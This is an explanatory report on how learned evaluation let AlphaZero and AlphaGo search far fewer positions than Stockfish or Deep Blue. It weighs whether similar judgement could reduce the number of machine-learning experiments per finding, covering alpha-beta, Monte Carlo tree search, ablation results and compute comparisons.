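# Learned evaluation in game-playing AI as evidence that better judgement could cut machine-learning experiments

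## The thousandfold gap in positions searched and the argument built on it

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in late 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, examined roughly 60 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, an earlier account by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), gives speeds of 80,000 and 70 million positions a second, and a shorter match of 100 games in which Stockfish won none.

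Both programs in the longer match had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so the thousandfold gap in positions searched per second is also roughly a thousandfold gap per move. They drew 839 games, so they were not far apart in strength. The match therefore comes close to measuring how much less a program needs to search, for the same result or a slightly better one, when it has better judgement about where to look. The saving factor is the resources needed without the better judgement divided by the resources needed with it. Here it is about 1,000 if the resource is positions searched, though AlphaZero uses far more computation per position than Stockfish.

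DeepMind had made a similar comparison for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They attributed the difference to AlphaGo selecting positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely, an approach they thought was perhaps closer to how people play. The comparison shows that a program can reach professional strength in Go, the harder game, while evaluating a small fraction of the positions. But it is a much looser measure of the saving than AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, because chess and Go are different games, the human opponents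 were not comparable, and eighteen years of computer engineering separate the machines.

### Trees, evaluations and priors

A game tree starts from the current position, its root, and branches with each legal move and reply until the game ends. If a player has b legal moves on average (the branching factor) and a game lasts d moves, the tree holds about bᵈ sequences of play. Silver and colleagues put b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go. This gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Many sequences reach the same position by playing the same moves in a different order, but merging these duplicates still leaves too many positions to search. In his Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the number of possible Go positions at 10¹⁷⁰, more than the number of atoms in the universe (Hassabis (2024)).

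A program searches by generating part of this tree before it chooses a move. It follows several lines of play, evaluates the positions they reach, and works backwards to find the move with the best prospects against good replies. How much of the tree it must generate depends on how soon it can stop following each line and how many moves it tries at each step.

Stopping early requires an evaluation, which is an estimate of the final outcome from an unfinished position. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that a chess player who loses a piece does not need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. The Stockfish of 2016 computed its evaluation as a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, including material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. AlphaZero used a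 value network, which is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs the expected result as a single number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

To try fewer moves, a program needs some idea of which moves deserve attention before it searches from a position. AlphaZero's network also supplies this, as a probability for every legal move. These probabilities are called the prior, and a network that produces them is called a policy network. If a position has 35 legal moves and the prior gives one of them 60% and spreads the rest thinly over the others, the search will explore that move often and the others rarely, though it can shift its effort if the favoured move turns out badly. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes the policy network as narrowing the search and the value network as reducing its depth.

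Stockfish also had good methods for both jobs, so the thousandfold gap is between learned and hand-written judgement. It does not show how much searching a program avoids by having any judgement at all.

One AlphaGo result suggests how strong learned judgement can be on its own. Silver and colleagues had a policy network pick moves without any search, and it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move.

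### What an experiment is and what it costs

In machine learning, an experiment is a run that tests whether an idea works. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes a typical experiment, in which a researcher changes something in the training process, trains a new model from scratch, and checks whether it is better. For example, the researcher might order the training data differently and train a second model on the old order for comparison. Researchers have many such ideas but no reliable way to tell beforehand which ones will work, and practitioners have compared the process to alchemy.

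Every experiment takes engineering work to set up, computing time to run, and more work to interpret. Computing time is the part a laboratory can't easily increase at short notice. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, discusses experiments that each use 1% of a laboratory's computation. A laboratory could run at most a hundred of these at once, and only if it used its chips for nothing else. Smaller experiments use less computation, but researchers have to guess whether a result from a small model will carry over to a large one.

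Somebody therefore has to decide which experiments to run, a task called experiment selection. People in the field use "research taste" to mean skill at this task, at choosing problems and at interpreting results. Second Thoughts notes that some staff at the large AI companies have a reputation for research taste because the experiments they pick give useful results more often.

### The argument

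Put the chess result next to the shortage of computation for experiments, and an argument suggests itself.

1. In chess and Go, learned judgement about which moves to examine, and how good the resulting positions are, replaced most of the search without loss of strength.
2. Choosing experiments is also a search. From many possible experiments a researcher picks a few, and each result opens up further experiments.
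3. AI can acquire better judgement about experiments than researchers have now.
4. So AI could reach a given machine-learning finding with far fewer experiments, perhaps fewer by a similar factor.

On a modest reading, the conclusion is that better judgement saves some experiments, which hardly anyone would dispute. On a bold reading, better judgement cuts experiments by the same factor as positions searched, or at least by the same order of magnitude. Suppose that one proposed experiment in twenty would succeed if someone ran it. A researcher who picks at random runs twenty experiments on average for each success. One whose picks succeed half the time runs two, a tenfold reduction. Even perfect selection requires one experiment per success, so the reduction cannot exceed twentyfold. On this simple picture, a thousandfold reduction is possible only if at most one idea in a thousand works.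 The calculation changes if a finding depends on a long chain of choices, each building on the last, as a win at chess does. The bold reading therefore depends partly on whether research findings have that structure.

Stockfish is also an odd baseline for estimating how many experiments better judgement could save, because laboratories already employ people with good judgement, and in chess such people search far less than engines do. In DeepMind's own comparison, published by Silver and colleagues in 2018, a human grandmaster examines hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional engines tens of millions. AlphaZero therefore searched roughly a hundred times more than the grandmaster, and played far better. If human researchers resemble grandmasters more than they resemble Stockfish, these figures contain no example of a machine that needed fewer trials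 than the human expert.

### Who relies on it and who objects

Many people who forecast very fast AI progress expect better research taste to get more out of the computation available for experiments. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, AI research eventually runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI assistance. Second Thoughts shows how several factors could multiply to give such a figure, one of them a tenfold improvement in the choice of experiments. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which is sceptical of a runaway acceleration, lists agents with better experimental understanding among the scenario's assumptions. Davidson thinks a fixed stock of chips would hold AI research back less than economists' models imply, partly because experiments could be far better designed and unpromising runs stopped early. Davidson and Second Thoughts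 both argue from how researchers use their time and chips, and neither cites AlphaGo or AlphaZero in support.

Several people who do invoke AlphaGo come close to this argument but do not make it. Hassabis has said, in remarks published by the University of Cambridge, that all of DeepMind's work on games and science is about making search "tractable". He said that brute force will not find the solution among so many possibilities, so one trains a network to guide the search. DeepMind (2026) compares AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that explores possible computer programs, to AlphaGo, which explored possible moves. Both statements concern the search for a solution, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, rather than the number of training runs a laboratory needs per discovery.

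In Patel's interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of AI coding agents, describes plotting his own experiments as a tree. Each node is an experiment that succeeded, failed or gave a mixed result, and the follow-up experiments branch off from it. In a blog post about the interview, *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research* (2026), hypotheses are the nodes, runs are the branches, and some mixture of benchmark scores, taste in experiments and judgement about what is worth pursuing takes the place of the value function. The post's author calls the analogy between game search and research imperfect. Sutskever extends the idea of a value function from chess to mathematics and programming, where it would let a system learn from an unpromising direction long before reaching a final answer. He adds that anything one can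 do with a value function one can also do without it, only more slowly. He is talking about how models learn, but this report is about the same trade-off between judgement and trials.

The four-step argument is a reconstruction that joins what Hassabis and Jang say about search to what the forecasters expect of research taste. None of them concludes that experiments per finding would fall by a factor like the one in chess, so the argument's failure would not by itself refute any of them.

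The simplest objection is that judgement cannot replace trials. Davidson does not accept this objection but states it well: machine learning is empirical, nobody can work out from first principles what will succeed, and experiments take computation. Oliver Sourbut takes a middle position in *You can't skip exploration* (2025). Sourbut grants that a better reasoner chooses better experiments and gets results sooner, but argues that taste is specific to a field and that people acquire it mostly by experimenting there. AI systems might pick up some of it from laboratory records and interviews with experts, and copies of a system could pool what they learn. Even so, someone has to gain a good deal of experience before there is any taste to save experiments with.

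*AlphaTensor, Taste, and the Scalability of AI* places the difficulty before the search begins. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program, found new methods of matrix multiplication by treating the problem as a game. The essay argues that the scarce skill was seeing that the problem could be turned into a game that a model can play, and that more computation does not supply this skill. If this is right, a program's learned judgement starts to save effort only after people have done the part that needed the most taste.

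There is also some direct testimony on whether AI has this judgement. Jang worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were publicly available in spring 2026. The models carried out experiments very well and tuned training settings better than older automatic methods, but they chose the next experiment poorly and rarely stepped back from an unproductive line of work. This is one researcher's experience on one project, and Jang allowed that stronger models might change this completely. In the same conversation, Patel raised a difficulty that stronger models would not obviously remove. Anyone can check who won a finished game of Go, but he pointed out that no automatic procedure in 2015 could have picked out the paper on scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's performance and the resources spent on training it, from any number of other plots.

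Hassabis's criteria for problems suited to this approach are a useful first test of the analogy. They are a vast space of combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and chess meet all three. Whether machine-learning research does too depends partly on facts about the games that the headline figures don't include: which part of the search the networks removed, how much computation this took once training and the slower evaluation of each position are counted, and whether the saving kept growing as the programs learned from their own play.

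## How alpha-beta search and trained networks each shrink the tree

Chess programs skipped most of the game tree long before they used neural networks. Stockfish's main method is alpha-beta search, which skips a move only after proving that the move cannot change the final choice. The need for proof limits how much alpha-beta can save. AlphaZero neglects moves that its network rates poorly, without requiring proof, so it can neglect many more of them but may miss the best one.

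### Skipping moves that cannot matter

Alpha-beta is a faster way to carry out minimax, a procedure that Shannon (1950) explained with a small tree in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three numbers. The moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

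Call the moves A, B and C, and suppose that the replies lead to these evaluations (the lowest in each row is Shannon's and the others are invented):

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +3 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +5 | −6 |

Alpha-beta finds the same move with less work:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. White can now count on at least +1, and this guaranteed value is called alpha.
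2. It turns to B, where the first reply gives −7. Black can hold B to −7 or less, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to. The program skips them.
3. It turns to C, where the first reply gives −6, and skips the other two for the same reason.

The program has evaluated five positions instead of nine. In deeper trees it also tracks beta, the best result Black can count on, and uses it to skip White's moves in the same way.

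The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried B, then C, then A, each move would have turned out better than the last. No reply would have ruled out a move, so the program would have evaluated all nine positions before choosing A.

Now take a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d moves. It has bᵈ leaves, which are the positions at the bottom where the program applies its evaluation. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs only

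b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The Chess Programming Wiki credits the result to Michael Levin in 1961, and the classic mathematical treatment is by Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*.

The exponent halves because one strong reply is enough to show that a move is bad, but the program has to check every reply to show that a move is good. In the part of the tree it must examine, levels where it tries one move therefore alternate with levels where it tries all b. This reduces the number of leaves to roughly the square root of the full number.

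Alpha-beta shrinks the search tree enormously, but only up to a limit, because even a program that always guesses the best move must still check that the opponent has no good answer to it. Programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size when ordering moves by ordinary rules of thumb. A network that ordered the moves perfectly would cut at most a third of the leaves from such a tree. AlphaZero searched about a thousand times fewer positions than Stockfish, and better move ordering within alpha-beta cannot explain a difference that large.

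### Skipping moves without proof

Shannon saw that a program could save much more by giving up the guarantee. He distinguished a type A strategy, which examines every move to a fixed depth, from a type B strategy, which examines only selected moves and follows forceful ones further. He calculated that a type A program looking three moves ahead for each side would evaluate about a billion positions. At one position per microsecond, which he thought very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes per move. For comparison, he cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud while choosing a move, considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions.

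Shannon also warned that the selection must not throw out moves that only look bad at first sight, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives a well-known example, the Greek gift, in which White sacrifices a bishop for a pawn beside the black king. Before the sacrifice, the two sides have equal material and White has perhaps a little more space. A player has to follow the moves after the sacrifice to discover that White either gives checkmate or wins material. A filter that rejected moves losing a bishop for a pawn would discard the sacrifice before the search reached those later moves.

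Early programmers preferred type B, partly because they did not yet have alpha-beta. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Claude Shannon*, type B programs remained the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient exhaustive search made type A stronger. Programs that selected moves with poor judgement played worse than programs that did not select. The page describes most current programs as closer to type A, with some type B features.

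Stockfish combines safe alpha-beta cuts with others that rest on assumptions, a distinction Silver and colleagues draw in their 2017 account of AlphaZero. In null-move pruning, the program tries passing its turn. If the position is still good enough to cause a cut, it stops searching there, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. The assumption fails in positions where any move does harm, so the program uses simple rules to avoid null-move pruning in them. Futility pruning skips moves when even the largest expected change in the evaluation would not be enough to matter. With late-move reductions, the program searches moves late in its ordering to a smaller depth, and usually searches a move again if it does better than expected.

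### One simulation in AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly and returns most often to the moves that look best so far. It works in rounds called simulations, and each normally adds one position to the tree:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each step until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
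2. **Expansion.** It adds this position to the tree and lists the legal moves, each with no visits and an average value of zero.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position. The network returns a prior probability for each legal move and a value for the position.
4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path to the start. For each move on the path it adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the average, switching the sign between the two players.

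The score of a move a in a position s is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after the move, and P(s,a) is its prior. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give this rule in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind generalised into AlphaZero.

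The first term is larger for moves that have done well. The second is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move. An untried move's score rises slowly as the program visits the others.

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let c be 1.5. The table shows seven simulations with made-up evaluations. All the scores start at zero, so the program breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior.

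| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.26 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | B | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.34 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.37 | A | −0.1 |

The first simulation evaluates the position after A. The second goes one step deeper, to a reply by the opponent, and the result is worse for A. A's average falls to −0.1 and the program switches to B, which does well. By the seventh simulation, the program has tried B four times and A only twice, so A's score has risen back above B's and the program tries A again.

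If A and B keep returning their averages of −0.1 and +0.4, the program first tries C on the sixteenth simulation, after ten visits to B and five to A. With equal priors, it would have tried C by the third. The policy network narrows the search by postponing moves with low priors, possibly beyond the end of the thinking time, but it never rules them out. The value network limits its depth, because each simulation stops at a new position and uses the network's estimate instead of playing on to checkmate.

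When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, here B. Silver and colleagues explain in their AlphaGo paper that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values. One lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, but the search will visit that move many times only if later evaluations are also good.

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of researchers, himself included, learned to make a program try every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately skips some moves. It also averages over the replies it has tried, whereas minimax takes the opponent's best one. *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) concluded from this that the method was not applicable to chess, where one strong reply can ruin a position even if every other reply is harmless. A year later, AlphaZero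 showed that the method does work in chess. As the simulations add up, the search visits the opponent's strongest reply more and more often, so that reply comes to dominate the average. A good prior speeds this up by directing the search to that reply early.

A prior also needs to be broad enough. DeepMind trained two policy networks for AlphaGo. One imitated human experts, and the other started as a copy of the first and improved by playing games. Without search, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Yet AlphaGo played better with the imitation network as its prior. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network had learned to concentrate on the single best one. Drawing up a good shortlist is therefore a different skill from picking the best option, and a researcher who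 can run several experiments needs a good shortlist.

### How much each cut removes

To compare the cuts, we can start with a chess program that searches eight moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, with 35 moves available in every position. We can then limit it to the three most promising moves in each position, and finally also stop the search after four moves instead of eight.

| Moves tried per position | Depth | All leaves | Leaves with perfect alpha-beta |
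|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 161 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 17 |

Alpha-beta alone reduces 2.3 trillion leaves to about 3 million without losing accuracy, because the program chooses a move of the same value as if it had evaluated every leaf. Searching only three moves per position leaves 6,561 leaves even without alpha-beta, and also halving the depth leaves 81. AlphaZero sets no such fixed limits, but its priors and values have a similar effect.

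The last two cuts can change the answer. Keeping three moves fails when the best move is not among them. If the top three include the best move 95% of the time, independently at each of the eight levels, the search keeps the whole best line of play only about 66% of the time. At 99% per level, it keeps the whole line about 92% of the time. The program may still choose the right first move after losing part of the line, but small selection errors add up in a deep search. For comparison, the first choice of AlphaGo's network trained to imitate human experts matched the expert's move in 57% of positions.

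A search that stops at depth four fails when something important happens between the fifth and eighth moves and the evaluation does not account for it. Shannon noted that a simple evaluation makes no sense in the middle of an exchange. White may be a queen ahead just before Black recaptures, for example. Stockfish therefore follows captures and checks until the position is quiet before evaluating it.

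A good value network can replace many simulated games. Silver and colleagues took positions from human expert games of Go and predicted the winner of each in two ways. One was a single evaluation by the value network. The other was to play the position out 100 times, with their strongest policy network choosing the moves, and average the results. The single evaluation was almost as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation, which is a direct measurement of the computation saved by estimating an outcome instead of playing the game out.

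In principle, better evaluation can shrink the tree far more than better move ordering can. Shannon pointed out that the matchstick game Nim has an exact evaluation, a short calculation with binary numbers. A machine that uses it plays perfectly while looking only one move ahead. With an exact evaluation for chess, a program would need to examine only about 35 positions per move, whereas alpha-beta with perfect ordering still examines 3 million to reach a depth of only eight.

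### What the networks and the search each contribute

Improving the evaluation alone has produced a much smaller saving than AlphaZero's. David and colleagues replaced the hand-tuned evaluation in Falcon, a grandmaster-level chess program, with a trained network that was four times slower, and kept a form of alpha-beta search. With equal time, the new version scored 51.5 to 48.5 against the original over 100 games, so it played about as well while evaluating perhaps a quarter as many positions, though 100 games give only a rough estimate. With four times as long to think, it won 63.5 to 36.5, a lead of 96 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

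DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaGo separately, in a tournament between versions with different parts missing. Every version had five seconds per move on the same machine. The full program evaluated positions by averaging two estimates, one from the value network and one from a rollout, in which a fast and crude policy plays the game to the end and the program records the winner. Versions without the policy network used a simpler prior that relied on small patterns of stones. Silver and colleagues report these Elo ratings:

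| How the program evaluates positions | Simple prior | Policy network as prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 1457 | 2416 |
| Value network only | 1655 | 2177 |
| Both | 2077 | 2890 |

Removing the policy network from the full AlphaGo program lowered its rating by 813 points. Removing the rollouts alone lowered it by 713, and removing the value network alone lowered it by 474. With the policy network in place, crude rollouts were a better guide than the value network, and the two together were much better than either. They had different faults, because the value network estimated the result of strong play and the rollouts gave exact results of weak play. AlphaGo Zero later played without rollouts, so AlphaGo needed them because of its networks rather than because of Go itself.

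These differences in strength were measured at equal time, so they don't directly show how much computation the networks save. Another DeepMind test gives some idea. When the team increased AlphaGo's hardware from 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, its rating rose by 278 points. That is about a third of what the program lost without its policy network, although a weaker version might have gained more from the extra hardware.

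The policy network alone, choosing moves without search, had a rating of 1,517, so search and evaluation together added 1,373 points. AlphaGo Zero had a far better network, but search added even more. Silver and colleagues rate its raw network at 3,055 and the full program, with five seconds per move, at 5,185. That gap of 2,130 points would imply that the raw network wins about one game in 200,000. Elo ratings are not reliable at such extremes, but search clearly made the program much stronger.

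The raw network, which evaluated the board only once per move, came within 89 rating points of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier. That version was rated 3,144 in the same tournament and searched with 176 graphics processors. Better judgement had replaced nearly all of the older program's search with little loss of strength. When DeepMind combined the better network with search, the program became much stronger.

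A laboratory with better judgement about experiments could likewise reach its current findings with fewer experiments, or run as many as before and find more. The game programs suggest that trials remain valuable as judgement improves, so laboratories might not run fewer experiments even if each finding required far fewer.

### Chess networks that play without a search

The same comparison is possible in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. The policy version plays the move with the highest prior, which takes one network evaluation. The value version evaluates the position after each legal move, about 30 positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. The third version runs 400 simulations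 of tree search. The researchers also tested each version on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The puzzles have a single correct line of play, often with a surprising first move, so they show most clearly what a program misses when it doesn't search ahead. AlphaZero's policy network alone failed on 44% of them, but with 400 search simulations the program failed on only about 4%.

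The table also shows that Leela, with about 30 evaluations, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Leela's better network therefore reduced the number of positions evaluated roughly thirteenfold, though it was also larger and took more computation per position. Search was still useful with the better network, as 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's policy, compared with 693 to AlphaZero's.

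Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to find out how well a program could play without search. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts the winning chances that Stockfish would assign. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network could not play this well from memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

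The network's Lichess rating was 2299 against bots, nearly 600 points lower than against people, although the two ratings come from different pools of players. It also scored 2299 in the tournament, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data scored 2711. Larger networks came closer to Stockfish, but the gains shrank, with ratings of 2025 at 9 million parameters, 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. The researchers conclude that perfect imitation of Stockfish is still out of reach and may require more than extra scale.

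This network plays without searching, but it was trained on the results of searches that Stockfish had already done. The training data contained 15.3 billion Stockfish ratings at 50 milliseconds each, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days to produce.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network designed for playing strength rather than to copy a search engine faithfully. One of the paper's examples is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. The network finds the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. Search has trouble with fortresses because looking deeper only turns up more moves that achieve nothing. A good evaluation can therefore supply knowledge that more search would supply slowly or not at all, though the team chose this position to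 make the point.

The strongest chess programs combine search with a trained network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists of April 2026. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, while Stockfish still uses alpha-beta but now evaluates positions with a small neural network.

### Looking ahead inside the network

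A program may look ahead even without a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy network from Leela only recognises patterns on the current board or also works out what will happen next. The network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities in one pass through 15 layers.

The researchers chose puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version does not, which left about 22,500 of 900,000. In each puzzle, the first player makes the one winning move, the opponent replies, and the first player follows up. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the network's confidence in the winning move fell.

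The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important, although nobody had played that move yet. Interfering with it in one of the middle layers could lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle had a much smaller effect on average, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the two positions.

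The researchers then found a component that often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or by an equivalent amount. They also trained a simple program to read the follow-up move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time in positions where the network had found a single best line.

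Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles in which the network would probably look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The evidence also covers only a short sequence of moves, and a network with 15 layers can perform only a limited number of steps.

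Some of what looks like instant judgement in a trained network is a short calculation that it learned to do internally. Each position that AlphaZero or Leela evaluates adds one to the count of positions searched, however many future moves the network takes into account. The drop in that count therefore overstates how much the networks reduced the need to look ahead.

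## Positions searched against total computation

AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did several hundred times more arithmetic during their games because it used far more computation on each position. If we also count the computation used to train AlphaZero, whether it saved anything depends on which resource we measure and how many games it plays after training.

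### What the matches measured

DeepMind's first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in 2017, was a poor measure of their difference in strength. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew 72. According to Silver and colleagues, both programs had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran 64 threads with a one-gigabyte hash table. A chess program stores positions it has already searched in this table, so that it can reuse the results when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, or about four billion per move, far more than a gigabyte can hold. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, lists the small hash table among the complaints of computer chess enthusiasts. They also objected to the unusual number of cores and to the fixed minute per move, which stopped Stockfish from spending longer on difficult positions.

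The 2018 match addressed these objections. Stockfish used its settings from the 2016 championship final, which Silver and colleagues give as 44 threads on 44 cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and tables of solved endgames. It also managed its own time, while AlphaZero simply spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.45%, reducing its lead from about 100 Elo points to 52. The conditions of the first match had probably inflated AlphaZero's score, but it still won the 2018 match clearly. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong book of prepared openings.

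AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish when both had equal time, so the games in which it had less time are the most useful for measuring the saving at equal strength. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. McGourty notes that it lost with a thirtieth. The programs would have been equally strong somewhere in between, where AlphaZero examined between 10,000 and 30,000 times fewer positions than Stockfish. The usual figure of 1,000, which applies to equal time, therefore understates the saving at equal strength.

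The result in shogi was similar. AlphaZero won 46% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program, while using a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time and examining about 40,000 times fewer positions.

These factors apply to long games on fast machines. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the saving would probably be smaller if both programs had to move quickly.

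### The arithmetic behind each position

The following is a rough estimate, worked out here from the programs' published specifications. It is not a measurement by DeepMind.

AlphaZero's chess network has 39 main layers, and each computes 256 numbers for every one of the 64 squares. To compute one of these numbers, a layer takes the square and its eight neighbours, multiplies each of the 256 numbers that the previous layer produced for each of those nine squares by a trained weight, and adds up the products. One layer therefore needs

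64 × 256 × 9 × 256 ≈ 37.7 million

multiply-adds, meaning a multiplication followed by an addition. The first layer needs fewer, because the description of the board has only 119 numbers per square. The 39 layers need about 1.45 billion multiply-adds in total, and the layers that turn their output into move probabilities and a value bring this to about 1.5 billion. At 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero does about 90 trillion multiply-adds a second.

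Stockfish's 44 cores each ran at 2.2 billion cycles a second, or 97 billion together. At 60 million positions a second, that is about 1,600 cycles per position. In that time Stockfish has to make the move, look the position up in its hash table, evaluate it if necessary, and decide whether to search further.

| | AlphaZero | Stockfish | AlphaZero relative to Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million | 1/1,000 |
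| Work per position | 1.5 billion multiply-adds | 1,600 cycles | about 930,000 times |
| Work per second | 90 trillion multiply-adds | 97 billion cycles | about 930 times |

The last column assumes one operation per cycle, but a processor core can often complete several simple operations in a cycle. If we assume three, AlphaZero did about 300 times as much work per second as its opponent, rather than 930 times. If AlphaZero gets only enough time to match its opponent's strength, the ratio falls further, to between 10 and 90. For shogi, which has a larger board, the same method gives a ratio between 4 and 12 when AlphaZero gets a hundredth of Elmo's time. AlphaZero did more arithmetic than its opponent under all of these assumptions.

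However, multiply-adds and processor cycles are not really comparable. AlphaZero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. They do one kind of arithmetic in bulk, and each operation uses far fewer resources than a cycle of a general-purpose core. The estimate also ignores the 44 ordinary cores in AlphaZero's machine, and the two programs may count positions differently.

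AlphaZero may well have needed less money or electricity than Stockfish to play at equal strength. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one of its chips to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. If AlphaZero's machine cost three times as much per hour as Stockfish's, it would still have been three to ten times cheaper per game, because it needed only a tenth to a thirtieth of the time. Part of that saving would be due to the chips' design, because Stockfish could not use such chips.

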